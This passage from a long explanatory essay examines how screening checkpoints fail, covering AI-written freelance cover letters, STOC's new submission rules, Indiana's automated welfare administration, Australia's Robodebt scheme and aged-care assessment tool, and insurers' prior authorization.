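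To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade proposals from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had evidently read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, but a proposal got no points for them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. In a small sample, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application, which averaged only 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT.

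Employers could learn something about a worker even from a minute and a half spent on a proposal. Among workers with similar reputations and from the same part of the world, one whose proposal was a standard deviation more tailored was as likely to get the job as one who bid about $26 less, when the average bid was $149. Employers put no clear value on general writing quality. Workers wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, and those who got the job with a tailored proposal were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. The link between tailoring and finishing with five stars became too weak to detect once Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort and for how efficiently each worker turned time into tailored text. So tailoring seems to have mattered because it was evidence of effort, as Spence's model implies.

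In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Its proposals averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and workers who spent longer on an application with the tool got lower scores. By the spring and summer of 2024, employers valued an extra standard deviation of tailoring at only about $15. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a job would finish with a five-star rating, while effort, which employers can't observe, still did.

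The remaining $15 is odd, because employers were apparently still paying for something that had stopped predicting good work. They may have been slow to adjust. Or it may still have predicted good work, but too weakly for the researchers to detect with only 1,659 hired workers in the later period, down from 8,185 in the earlier one.

Applications per job also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 after it. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers considered about 17 of them, up from 12. So employers were ignoring a larger share of applications just as the ones they read became less informative. Other changes in the market may account for part of the increase, but people are likely to apply for more jobs when applying takes less work.

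### A market without the signal

These figures don't show who lost work. To estimate that, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it with the signal removed. In the simulation, workers compete only on price, and employers judge ability from an applicant's reputation, country and speed of response. In the table, surplus means people's net gain from a hire.

| | Change when letters carry no information |
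|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

Without cover letters, employers are almost unaffected because they get worse work but pay less for it. Applicants compete harder on price, and the average winning bid falls from about $108 to $103. Able workers tend to have better uses for their time, so they can't cut their prices as far. Those with the highest costs lose the most, and employers hire them 24% less often.

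Some of the workers' losses are also offset, because nobody spends time on proposals any more and the people who now get the jobs give up less to do them. As a result, the total can be only 1% lower even after a large change in who works.

An employer who applied the formula for a checkpoint's value to these letters would find that they contributed nothing. That would be correct by the employer's own records, but the losses fall on able applicants who don't get the job, and no employer records those losses.

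The 19% figure comes from a simulation that depends on some strong assumptions. The simulation removes the signal completely, while in the real market tailoring lost about two fifths of its value. The model also keeps everything else as it was before ChatGPT, including the number of applicants and how much AI helps them with the job itself. Employers in the model don't look for new ways to judge applicants, such as a short test.

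The most doubtful part is the measure of ability. Galdin and Silbert never observe ability but infer it from how much time a worker spent on an application, assuming that effort is easier for abler workers. A conscientious worker, or one who badly wanted that particular job, therefore counts as able. The five-star ratings suggest that whatever effort reflected was useful to employers, but Spence's argument requires effort to be easier for abler workers, and that remains an assumption of the model. The model also implies that over a quarter of workers would have paid to be hired, probably because they wanted good reviews, whose future value it leaves out.

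### What employers used instead

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the same writing tool using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans got the tool, and employers couldn't see who had it. This let the researchers use a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much letters changed among workers who got the tool and subtracted the change over the same months among workers who didn't, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. GPT-4, a much better general-purpose model than its predecessor, had come out a month before the tool, so they had to assume that any difference in its effect on the two groups had settled by the time the tool launched.

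The study measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job post. Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations overall, and by 1.31 among workers who used the tool because they had access. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most, so the letters of good and bad writers became more alike.

After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer to an applicant) fell by 52%. That figure comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, not from the difference-in-differences design, so GPT-4 or something else that changed that spring may have contributed. The fall began in the first month, which suggests that the tool caused it. It was also larger among employers who had hired on the site before (51%) than among those who hadn't (28.5%), probably because people who knew what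 applications used to look like noticed the change sooner.

Letters written without the site's tool also lost about 36% of their value. Some of the workers who wrote them may have used ChatGPT, but others presumably wrote their letters themselves and benefited less from the effort, because employers couldn't tell their letters from AI-written ones.

Employers relied more on work histories. The link between callbacks and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. There was no comparable change at the final stage, the job offer. The shares of jobs filled and completed didn't visibly change, and neither did wages.

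It makes sense that wages stayed stable rather than falling 5% as in the simulation, because letters had lost only part of their value by September 2023 and employers could still rely on reviews. Cui and colleagues didn't estimate the ability of the people hired, which changed most in the simulation. A manager at Freelancer.com who watched only the number of jobs filled and the average wage would have seen nothing wrong, whether or not that ability had fallen.

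A work history passes Spence's test fairly well. Good reviews are easier to earn for people who do good work, and a language model can't generate a three-year record of them. But workers can't get a review until they've had a job. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers had never won a job on the site, although they sent only about an eighth of the applications. Reputation, country and speed of response together explained only about 3% of the variation in the kind of ability that letters had revealed. Employers who rely on reviews are therefore using different information, which doesn't help them find talented beginners.

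Cui and colleagues' data end in September 2023, and there seems to be no comparable evidence on what employers do in 2026. The researchers also warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants may have fewer other ways to show what they can do.

### The case against the old letters

Every applicant spent time producing the signal, including those who had no chance of getting the job. An average job drew 29 applicants, who spent about a minute and a half each, or some 43 minutes in total. Nearly all of that time came from people who weren't hired. The total is small for a job paying about $113, but if 29 people applied for a salaried post and each spent an hour on the letter, they would spend 29 hours. The employer doesn't pay for this time, so it has little reason to keep the application short.

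A letter, like a long benefits form, can also be easiest for people it isn't meant to favor. A good programmer with poor English may need longer to write one than a mediocre programmer with good English, so an employer who relies on letters can end up selecting for fluency. This problem may have been limited on Freelancer.com, because employers there put no clear value on polished writing itself. But understanding a job post and responding to its details also takes longer in a second language.

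Evidence suggests that some of the old burden was useless. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton studied software that mainly corrected job seekers' spelling and grammar. Cui and colleagues report that it improved users' chances of being hired, and that the employers who hired them were no less satisfied. This is compatible with the collapse of tailoring, because applicants using a grammar checker still have to work out what the job involves, whereas the site's tool did that for them too. If this explanation is right, employers could have stopped demanding polished prose without losing anything, and kept the part that required applicants to think about the job.

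### Replacing the lost cost

Any new hurdle should be judged as the letter was, by whether it is easier for people who have the quality sought. One possible hurdle is a limit on applications. Freelancer.com gives free members 6 bids a month and sells plans with 50 or 100 bids for a few dollars. A worker with six bids can't send a seventh application even if AI writes it, so she has a reason to save her bids for jobs she is likely to win. But because members can buy more bids, the limit restricts people least if they are willing to pay, whether or not they are good at the work.

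Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could hire workers on short exploratory contracts and learn about them on the job. These trials do well on Spence's test because people who can do the work find them easier. They also remain useful if the applicant uses AI, since the employer sees the quality of work that the person and the AI produce together. But somebody has to pay for the time, and unpaid trials would burden applicants more than the old letters did.

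Academic conferences have a similar problem with papers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem or the field. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their results at the conference. For 2027 the committee therefore limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymous submission, made all submissions public and required a video of an author explaining the paper. The committee allows authors and reviewers to use AI, and calls the rules experiments.

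The limit of five papers per author mainly rations the committee's time. A professor who has written six good papers with six students has to drop one, unless the committee grants an exception, which STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to request, but a stranger with one generated paper is unaffected. The limit also makes prolific authors choose their best work, which they can only do well if they understand it. Even with the limit, STOC listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, though there might have been more without it. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely, and perhaps many more without new rules.

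Public, named submission should discourage established researchers from sending in half-finished drafts, because it puts their reputations at risk. But someone from outside the field has little reputation to lose, and the committee is particularly worried about authors who don't know its standards. Names also make it easier for reviewers to favour famous people, much as Freelancer.com's employers came to rely more on reputation scores.

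The video comes closest to what Spence described. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes with at least one author visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. Someone who understands the proof can probably record the talk in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't has to learn the proof first or read out a script. Scripts make the video weaker evidence of understanding, because AI can write them and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. In *Shock, vindication, regret*, an October 2026 AFP interview, the theorist Russell Impagliazzo said AI now looks set to do most of the solving, which leaves humans to verify and explain, "until next year". If he is right, a recorded explanation won't be good evidence of understanding for long.

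Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Each video is 25 minutes long, so watching every one once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Even an unwatched video may be a deterrent if authors believe somebody might watch it.

*Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post about the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more generally that rules which make a process more onerous lead people to hand more of the work to language models. ICML's organisers hid watermarks in papers to catch reviewers who were using AI against the rules, then checked some 800 flagged reviews by hand. The post predicts that people will look for the watermarks next time. This objection is serious for any requirement that people can meet in private, such as writing a script for a video, but less so for live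 questions. When STOC is about to accept a paper, it could hold a ten-minute call with the paper's authors, which would burden far fewer people than the video does.

The committee says it will find out which policies work and keep improving them. That will be difficult, because it introduced all of them at once and for everyone. The video is probably the easiest to assess. Some reviewers could judge papers without seeing the videos, and the committee could then check whether the papers those reviewers found weakest were also the ones whose authors explained them badly in the videos.

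## Welfare administration: caseworkers in Indiana and compliance officers in Australia

Officials have traditionally done some of the work of applying for welfare, such as pointing out a missing payslip, looking up an old letter in the file or phoning an employer. The US state of Indiana began cutting back much of this help in 2007, after hiring IBM to automate its welfare administration. Australia's federal government did something similar in 2016, when it automated the recovery of overpaid benefits. Many people in Indiana lost their benefits, and hundreds of thousands of Australians received demands for money they didn't owe.

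### Indiana before and after IBM

Indiana runs three large federal programmes for people on low incomes. SNAP, formerly called food stamps, pays for groceries; TANF gives cash to poor families with children; and Medicaid pays medical bills. Applicants list their household's members, income and expenses, supply documents to prove them, and usually have an interview. Recipients must recertify, or prove again that they qualify, every six months for TANF, every six to 12 months for SNAP and every 12 months for Medicaid.

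Before Indiana automated its welfare administration, each family had a caseworker at the county welfare office who met them in person and guided them through the whole application, according to *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023). Officials worried that these personal relationships invited fraud, and one caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000. One person controlled each case from start to finish, a risk that segregation of duties in software also addresses. Still, Indiana's SNAP error rates were only slightly above the national average and lower than those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

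In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. People would now apply online or by phone, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. The state still made the final decision on eligibility. Software put each piece of work into a central queue, so applicants spoke to a different person on every call and nobody was responsible for a family's case.

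The new system also made much less allowance for mistakes. Staff often treated an error on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the resulting notice didn't identify the error. Because IBM wanted every record in electronic form, recipients had to resubmit documents that the county office already held on paper. One missing document was enough for a refusal of benefits, and the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents by early 2009. Call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended refusing an application just to make their processing times look better. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, a woman in hospital with terminal cancer missed her phone interview, rang to explain, and lost her benefits anyway.

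### Who lost benefits

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the expansion in January 2009, leaving 33 of the 92 counties with the old offices. Wu and Meyer linked welfare records for nearly 3 million people to tax data and compared the two groups of counties, using the same difference-in-differences method that Cui and colleagues applied to cover letters. They left out the two largest counties, which include Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because these were too different from the rest. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years before the rollout, so it is reasonable to attribute the later gap to the new system.

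| Automated counties compared with the others | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment one year after automation | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Change in share of recipients leaving each month, in percentage points | +0.74 | +1.05 | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Enrolment six years after automation | −3% (could be chance) | no difference | −2% |

County managers could easily have missed this loss if they looked only at their own figures. In the counties that joined in 2008, the share of people on SNAP had fallen by 3% or less six months after the switch, because the recession was bringing in new applicants. The loss shows up only when those counties are compared with counties where SNAP was growing quickly.

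The three programmes serve different people, which might explain why TANF lost so many more, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three before the rollout. Over three years, TANF enrolment in this group fell by 11.5% and SNAP by 4.2%, while Medicaid hardly changed. These people dealt with the same call centres for all three programmes, so the difference has to come from the programmes' procedures. TANF recipients had to prove their eligibility most often and report every change in income, which gave them more chances to make a mistake that nobody would help them correct.

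### Ordeals

Some economists think making benefits tedious to get can be useful. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser (1982) wrote one of the papers that Wu and Meyer cite for this argument, now known as the theory of ordeals. The argument resembles Spence's account of job applications, with need in place of ability. The agency can't observe need perfectly, but someone who could earn a good wage loses more by wasting an hour.

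Suppose a benefit is worth $250 and claiming it takes ten hours. Someone who can earn $30 an hour would give up $300 to claim it, so she doesn't. Someone who can earn only $10 an hour would give up $100, so she does. The ordeal directs the money to the poorer person without anyone investigating either of them. But if the poorer person has three part-time employers and no car, she might need thirty hours instead of ten. She would then give up $300 too, and neither would claim. Poorer people give up less pay for each hour they spend claiming, but the paperwork often takes them longer, so the ordeal directs money to them only if the first effect is larger.

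In Indiana, automation seems to have screened out different people at application and at recertification. People who joined SNAP in the automated counties had pre-rollout incomes 8.9% lower than otherwise expected, and disability was 6.7% more common among them. So the people deterred from applying were relatively well off, as the theory of ordeals predicts. But people who left SNAP in those counties also had incomes 7.9% lower than expected, and disability was 5.1% more common among them, so at recertification the system was removing people who needed the help.

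Wu and Meyer argue that burdens deter both the least needy, who don't think the benefit is worth the trouble, and the most needy, who can't cope with the process. The least needy are more common among new applicants because they don't stay on benefits for long, while the most needy are more common among people who are recertifying. The two effects nearly cancel out in the average. People remaining on SNAP had incomes 2.8% lower than expected, so an official who looked only at the whole caseload would have concluded that automation had slightly improved the targeting of benefits.

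The data on people who left SNAP show that people who would normally have stayed lost their benefits, but not necessarily that the neediest recipients were most at risk. In normal times, some people leave because they have started earning more. Even if the new system had cut people off at random, the average person leaving would have been poorer than before the change, because a random recipient is poorer than someone who has just found a better job. However, enrolment fell further in counties with more poverty, which is some evidence that the neediest were most at risk.

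The result for people joining SNAP has a similar weakness. Some of those counted as new recipients had probably lost their benefits a few months earlier and returned, which would make newcomers look needier even if the application deterred nobody. Wu and Meyer think such returns explain why SNAP entry recovered so quickly.

One of the state's aims was to reduce fraud, and it may have partly succeeded. The share of SNAP cases receiving too much money fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. That figure covers the whole state, including counties that kept their caseworkers, so it isn't clear how much of the fall was due to IBM. Even if all of it was, an agency that wants to use an ordeal to reduce fraud could put it at the application stage, where it seems to do some good, and make recertification easy. Wu and Meyer recommend adapting procedures to each stage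 in this way.

After automation, the same people were entitled to benefits and still had to prove it. Caseworkers had previously done part of that work by telling people which documents to bring and sorting out mistakes before they led to a refusal. Recipients now had to do this themselves, and they were worse at it because they handled one case a year rather than hundreds. The agency could count the caseworkers' hours as a saving without accounting for the hours recipients spent on hold.

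### How Australia used to check for overpayments

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings as they go, and the Department of Human Services used to compare these reports with the tax office's records once a year to find people it might have overpaid. A mismatch could mean someone had concealed income, but there were many innocent explanations.

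The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, described the old procedure in its 2023 report, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints a long extract. Each year the department picked out about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there wasn't one, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department demanded money only after these steps.

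In 2015 the Australian government approved a plan to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. The plan was part of a budget package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department first ran pilots and a manual version, then in 2016 launched an online system designed to involve staff as little as possible. The scheme later became known as Robodebt.

Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients telling them to go online and explain the difference between the two sets of records. If a recipient didn't reply, or couldn't disprove the tax office's figure, the software spread the reported income evenly over the period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated any difference as a debt, often adding a 10% penalty. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week,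 as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

### How averaging creates a debt

The following example uses simplified benefit rules. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the Australian financial year, which ends in June. The benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 that a recipient earns in that fortnight. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

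Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Divided by 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each.

| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit due for all 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |
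| Benefit she received | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

With a 10% penalty, she supposedly owes A$6,435. The tax records and her own reports are all correct. The calculation is wrong because it moves half her wages into months when she had no work, which are the months the benefit is meant to cover. If the employer had stated that she worked only until December, the software would have got the right answer, but employers didn't have to give a more precise period than the financial year.

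Replying to the letter might not have helped her either. The website asked recipients to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned. She would have seen A$26,000, recognised it as her earnings for that year, and confirmed it. Nobody warned people that the department would then average the figure and use it against them.

### What the compliance officers had been doing

Because officers had time to review only about 20,000 mismatches a year, they chose the most promising. That was about one in 14 of the roughly 290,000 a year that the plan covered. At that pace, reviewing all 866,857 would have taken 43 years. The government assumed that the unexamined files also contained large debts. The Commission thought the officers' reviews had probably already found most of the money, and that a mismatch didn't necessarily mean there was a debt.

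Nobody seems to have intended this limit to protect recipients, but it gave the department a reason to leave people alone. Suppose a manual review costs A$400. The department loses money on any file where it expects to recover less than that, so it doesn't open those files. If an automatic letter costs A$2, the department gains by writing to people who have a one in 100 chance of owing A$1,000, because it expects to recover an average of A$10 from each. Ninety-nine of every 100 such letters go to people who owe nothing, and each of them may lose a day looking for old payslips. Robodebt was worse than this example because averaging made many people who owed nothing appear to be in debt.

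Officers had also gathered the evidence, and they could legally require an employer to hand over pay records, which a former employee could only ask for. Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. The department also deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

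Many people never replied. The department should have expected this, because only about 40% of recipients had made contact in the 2015 pilots. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. When someone didn't reply in the manual process, the officer had other ways of finding out, but under Robodebt the person was given a debt. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

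An officer could also notice when a result made no sense. In the example, anyone who opened the woman's file would see that she claimed benefits only from January and ask when her job ended. Employees did notice that averaging was wrong. Riotact (2023) quotes a former employee who told the Commission that staff at one service centre had considered the method illegal and unfair "from day one". According to The Canberra Times, public servants testified that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

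Employees who noticed a problem could do less about it under the new process. Before, an officer who found an innocent explanation could close the file, and the person had no debt. Employees who objected to averaging in 2017 had to persuade senior managers to change the whole scheme. Some could not correct even a single case. A welfare rights service told a parliamentary inquiry that employees had been unable to override automated processes for a client with a brain injury (report reprinted in barnoldlaw, 2022).

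### The law and the warnings

The department responsible for social security policy had warned about averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014 its lawyers pointed out that the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and they doubted that averaging was consistent with this. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation, but by early March the proposal prepared for the cabinet said it would not. The proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way the department assessed income would stay the same.

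Others objected that nobody had tested the idea, including an assistant director in the compliance branch who expressed reservations in 2014 (Macdonald 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The department later rolled the scheme out nationally without properly evaluating the pilots or the manual version, and without testing its screens with recipients.

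By January 2017 newspapers had reported many obviously wrong debts, and welfare groups had explained in detail what was causing them. The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent then, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the original online system and another 928,751 under two later versions, so about four fifths of all the reviews came after the problem was public.

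The outside checks failed too. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, as saying that four of them were ineffective, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials first gave it a new legal opinion that supported averaging, and handed over the unfavourable 2014 opinion only when pressed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while the cabinet submission was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

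After a tribunal cancels one person's debt, the department can still use the same calculation on the next person. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues. It also recommended better ways for frontline staff to report problems and for managers to respond.

### What Robodebt cost

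The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, and in 2020 it decided to cancel those that relied on averaging. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Many others had received a debt notice but hadn't paid. The harm went beyond money, and the press reported a young man's suicide within months of the national launch.

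There have been two class action settlements. In the 2021 settlement, described in the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government also consented to court declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made. The court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the law firm administering the payments expects to pay fixed amounts between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

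News reports often put the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, A$1.76 billion of this is debts that the government cancelled or refunded. Most of that isn't a loss in the ordinary sense, because the government either returned money it had wrongly taken or gave up money it had never received. The two settlements and the costs of the second one come to about A$660 million. The government spent this on top of the refunds and the cost of running the scheme, which it had expected to bring in more than A$1 billion.

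### Would people have done the same?

Automation was arguably not to blame in either case. Robodebt was unlawful, and some officials concealed this. In the manual version of 2015, staff handled the cases but still averaged the tax office's income figures by hand to raise a debt when the recipient didn't respond. Having staff handle the cases didn't protect recipients when those staff were instructed to apply the wrong rule.

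The number of cases is harder to explain without automation. The department carried out about 1.15 million reviews under the online versions of the scheme. At 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed 57 years, and ten times as many officers would have needed nearly six. Hiring them would have cost a great deal, and the Commission found that keeping recipients away from staff was vital to the expected savings. The government would have had much less reason to adopt the policy if it had needed to pay for a proper review of each file. Officers doing those reviews would also have obtained pay records from employers, which would have shown that many of the debts didn't exist.

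Some of the harm would have remained even if averaging had been legal. If parliament had changed the law to allow it, the woman in the example would have legally owed A$5,850 because of wages she earned before she claimed anything. The Commission thought this retrospective change would certainly have met public and parliamentary opposition. Having to pass a law was itself a checkpoint, and officials avoided it by not mentioning averaging.

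The objection is stronger in Indiana, because IBM's system not only removed caseworkers but also had untrained operators, unanswered calls, lost documents and software faults, and Wu and Meyer measured their combined effect. SNAP enrolment in the automated counties began to recover around the time IBM agreed to a plan to correct its performance, several months before the state ended the contract and brought back more face-to-face contact. This suggests that a competent call centre would have done much less damage. Caseworkers could also be obstructive, and nobody measured how many eligible people the old offices had turned away.

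However, the old arrangement had limited how far such incompetence could spread. If one caseworker lost documents, the families on that caseworker's list suffered, and a colleague might notice. IBM's faults affected 59 counties, and the person answering the phone usually couldn't fix them. The automated systems in Indiana and Australia both exposed far more people to bad administration before anyone could stop it.

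### New rules, and an aged care tool without an override

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which people would have a clear way to seek review and the public could see the rules the software applies. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and held a consultation that ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* still listed the framework as something to develop.

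Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, introduced a bill in 2026 that would require human oversight and the power to override in high-risk decisions. According to a report carried in Kate Chaney (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards. A narrower duty to describe automated decisions in privacy policies takes effect on 10 December 2026, according to the *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's information regulator. This should improve on current disclosure. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that when the OAIC examined the websites of 23 agencies with the authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so.

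The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal laws, also says that any provision allowing automated decisions must specify, by position or title, the person who is ultimately responsible. This makes it clear whom to blame but doesn't give anyone time to look at a case. A department head who is formally responsible for a million decisions can't review them.

In Australia's newer aged care system, human assessors visit older people and record their needs, and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool uses the data to determine how much support each person gets. Since November 2025, assessors have been unable to override the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a senator at an inquiry asked what the assessors were for in that case. They still gather evidence, which Robodebt had stopped officers from doing, but they can't use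 what they notice to change the result.

The department had received 834 requests to review the tool's decisions by mid-2026, according to iTnews. Aged Care Guide reports results for some of them: reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore found fault with 59% of the decisions they ruled on. That isn't the tool's overall error rate, since people with a good case are more likely to ask for a review, though some people who received a wrong decision presumably didn't ask. The figure is still high, and the department never trialled the tool before the rollout.

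The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it. The Senate passed a bill to restore the override. There was a partial fix by September, but in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney complains that it covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". An assessor who has visited someone and thinks the tool's result is probably too low may still be unable to change it.

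## Health insurance: prior authorization and the doctor's signature

Australia's aged care assessors meet the person concerned but often can't change the software's result. Some doctors at American health insurers, by contrast, had the authority to approve claims but signed thousands of refusals a day without opening a patient's file. Their signature is one checkpoint in insurers' larger system for limiting spending, and prior authorization is the best-studied part of that system.

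### From request to appeal

Under prior authorization, an insurer pays for a treatment only if it has approved the treatment in advance. Suppose a doctor prescribes an expensive arthritis drug. Her office fills in the insurer's form, which might ask whether the patient has already tried cheaper drugs, and attaches medical records as proof. The insurer compares the request with its criteria and then approves it, refuses it or asks for more information, usually within one to five working days. After a refusal, the doctor can send a better request or appeal. If the insurer rejects the appeal, an outside reviewer can sometimes overrule it. Meanwhile, the patient waits, takes something else or pays the full price.

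Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. More than 30 million of them get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. In 2024, these plans handled about 1.7 prior authorization requests per member and fully or partly refused 7.7% of them, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

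Economists defend prior authorization because insurance removes the patient's reason to care about price. When somebody else is paying, she will take a $500 drug over a $20 one even if it is worth only $50 more to her. An insurer could charge her part of the price, but that also deters poor patients from taking drugs they need. Prior authorization instead has the doctor explain why this patient needs this drug. It is partly an ordeal, like a long benefits form, but the doctor does most of the paperwork, which also gives the insurer medical evidence.

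### What the forms save

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of prior authorization in Medicare's drug plans between 2007 and 2015. Private insurers run these plans and choose which drugs to restrict. In New York in 2009, for example, six of the nine standard plans for people on low incomes covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required prior authorization for it. When a low-income member's plan closes or becomes too expensive and she doesn't pick another, Medicare often assigns her to a new one at random. In the study, 91% of the members assigned this way stayed in their new plan. Similar people therefore faced different rules for the same drug by chance. They paid almost nothing for any drug their plan covered, so price can't explain the difference in what they took.

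Prior authorization reduced the number of people taking a restricted drug by 26.9%. About half of those deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. Across all drugs, the restrictions cut spending by about $96 per person a year, or 3.6%, and added about $10 in paperwork costs.

The $10 is less certain than the $96, because the researchers had no records of the requests. They took a cost of $22.48 per request and a rejection rate of 4% from earlier studies and surveys. But even if each request cost $200 and insurers rejected 15% of them, the savings from the restrictions would roughly cover the paperwork.

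The result depends on which drugs insurers restrict, and they mostly restrict expensive ones with few users. In a simulation that extended prior authorization to every unrestricted drug, the extra paperwork cost more than the restrictions saved, and about nine in ten patients who gave up a newly restricted drug took nothing in its place.

Prior authorization is more than a formality, even though insurers, like software approval boards, approve most requests. Of 100 patients who would take a drug if it were unrestricted, 73 take it under prior authorization. If insurers reject 4% of requests, doctors must have made about 76 requests, of which three failed. The other 24 patients went without the drug because nobody requested it for them. If the rejection rate were 15%, there would still have been no request for about half the patients who went without.

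Brot and colleagues suggest this happens because many patients learn about the requirement only at the pharmacy counter, and some never go back to the doctor to get the form filled in. In an industry survey they cite, doctors had started only 17% of requests when they wrote the prescription.

Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the lost drugs were worth to the people who would have taken them. The net benefit is

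B = C − V − P

where C is the reduction in drug spending, V is the value patients lose, and P is the cost of the paperwork. C − P is about $86 per person a year. To estimate V, the researchers looked at how drug use changed when people joined the low-income programme and their prices fell to almost nothing. If the patients who go without are those who value the drugs least, V is about $56 and prior authorization gains about $31 per person. If they are a random selection, V is about $207 and it loses about $120.

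Other ways of estimating demand give lower values for V. One gives only $70 even with random selection, though that estimate is very imprecise. What patients would pay is also a doubtful measure of what a drug does for them. Direct estimates of the effects on health were too imprecise to rule out either serious harm or a real benefit.

### Who goes without

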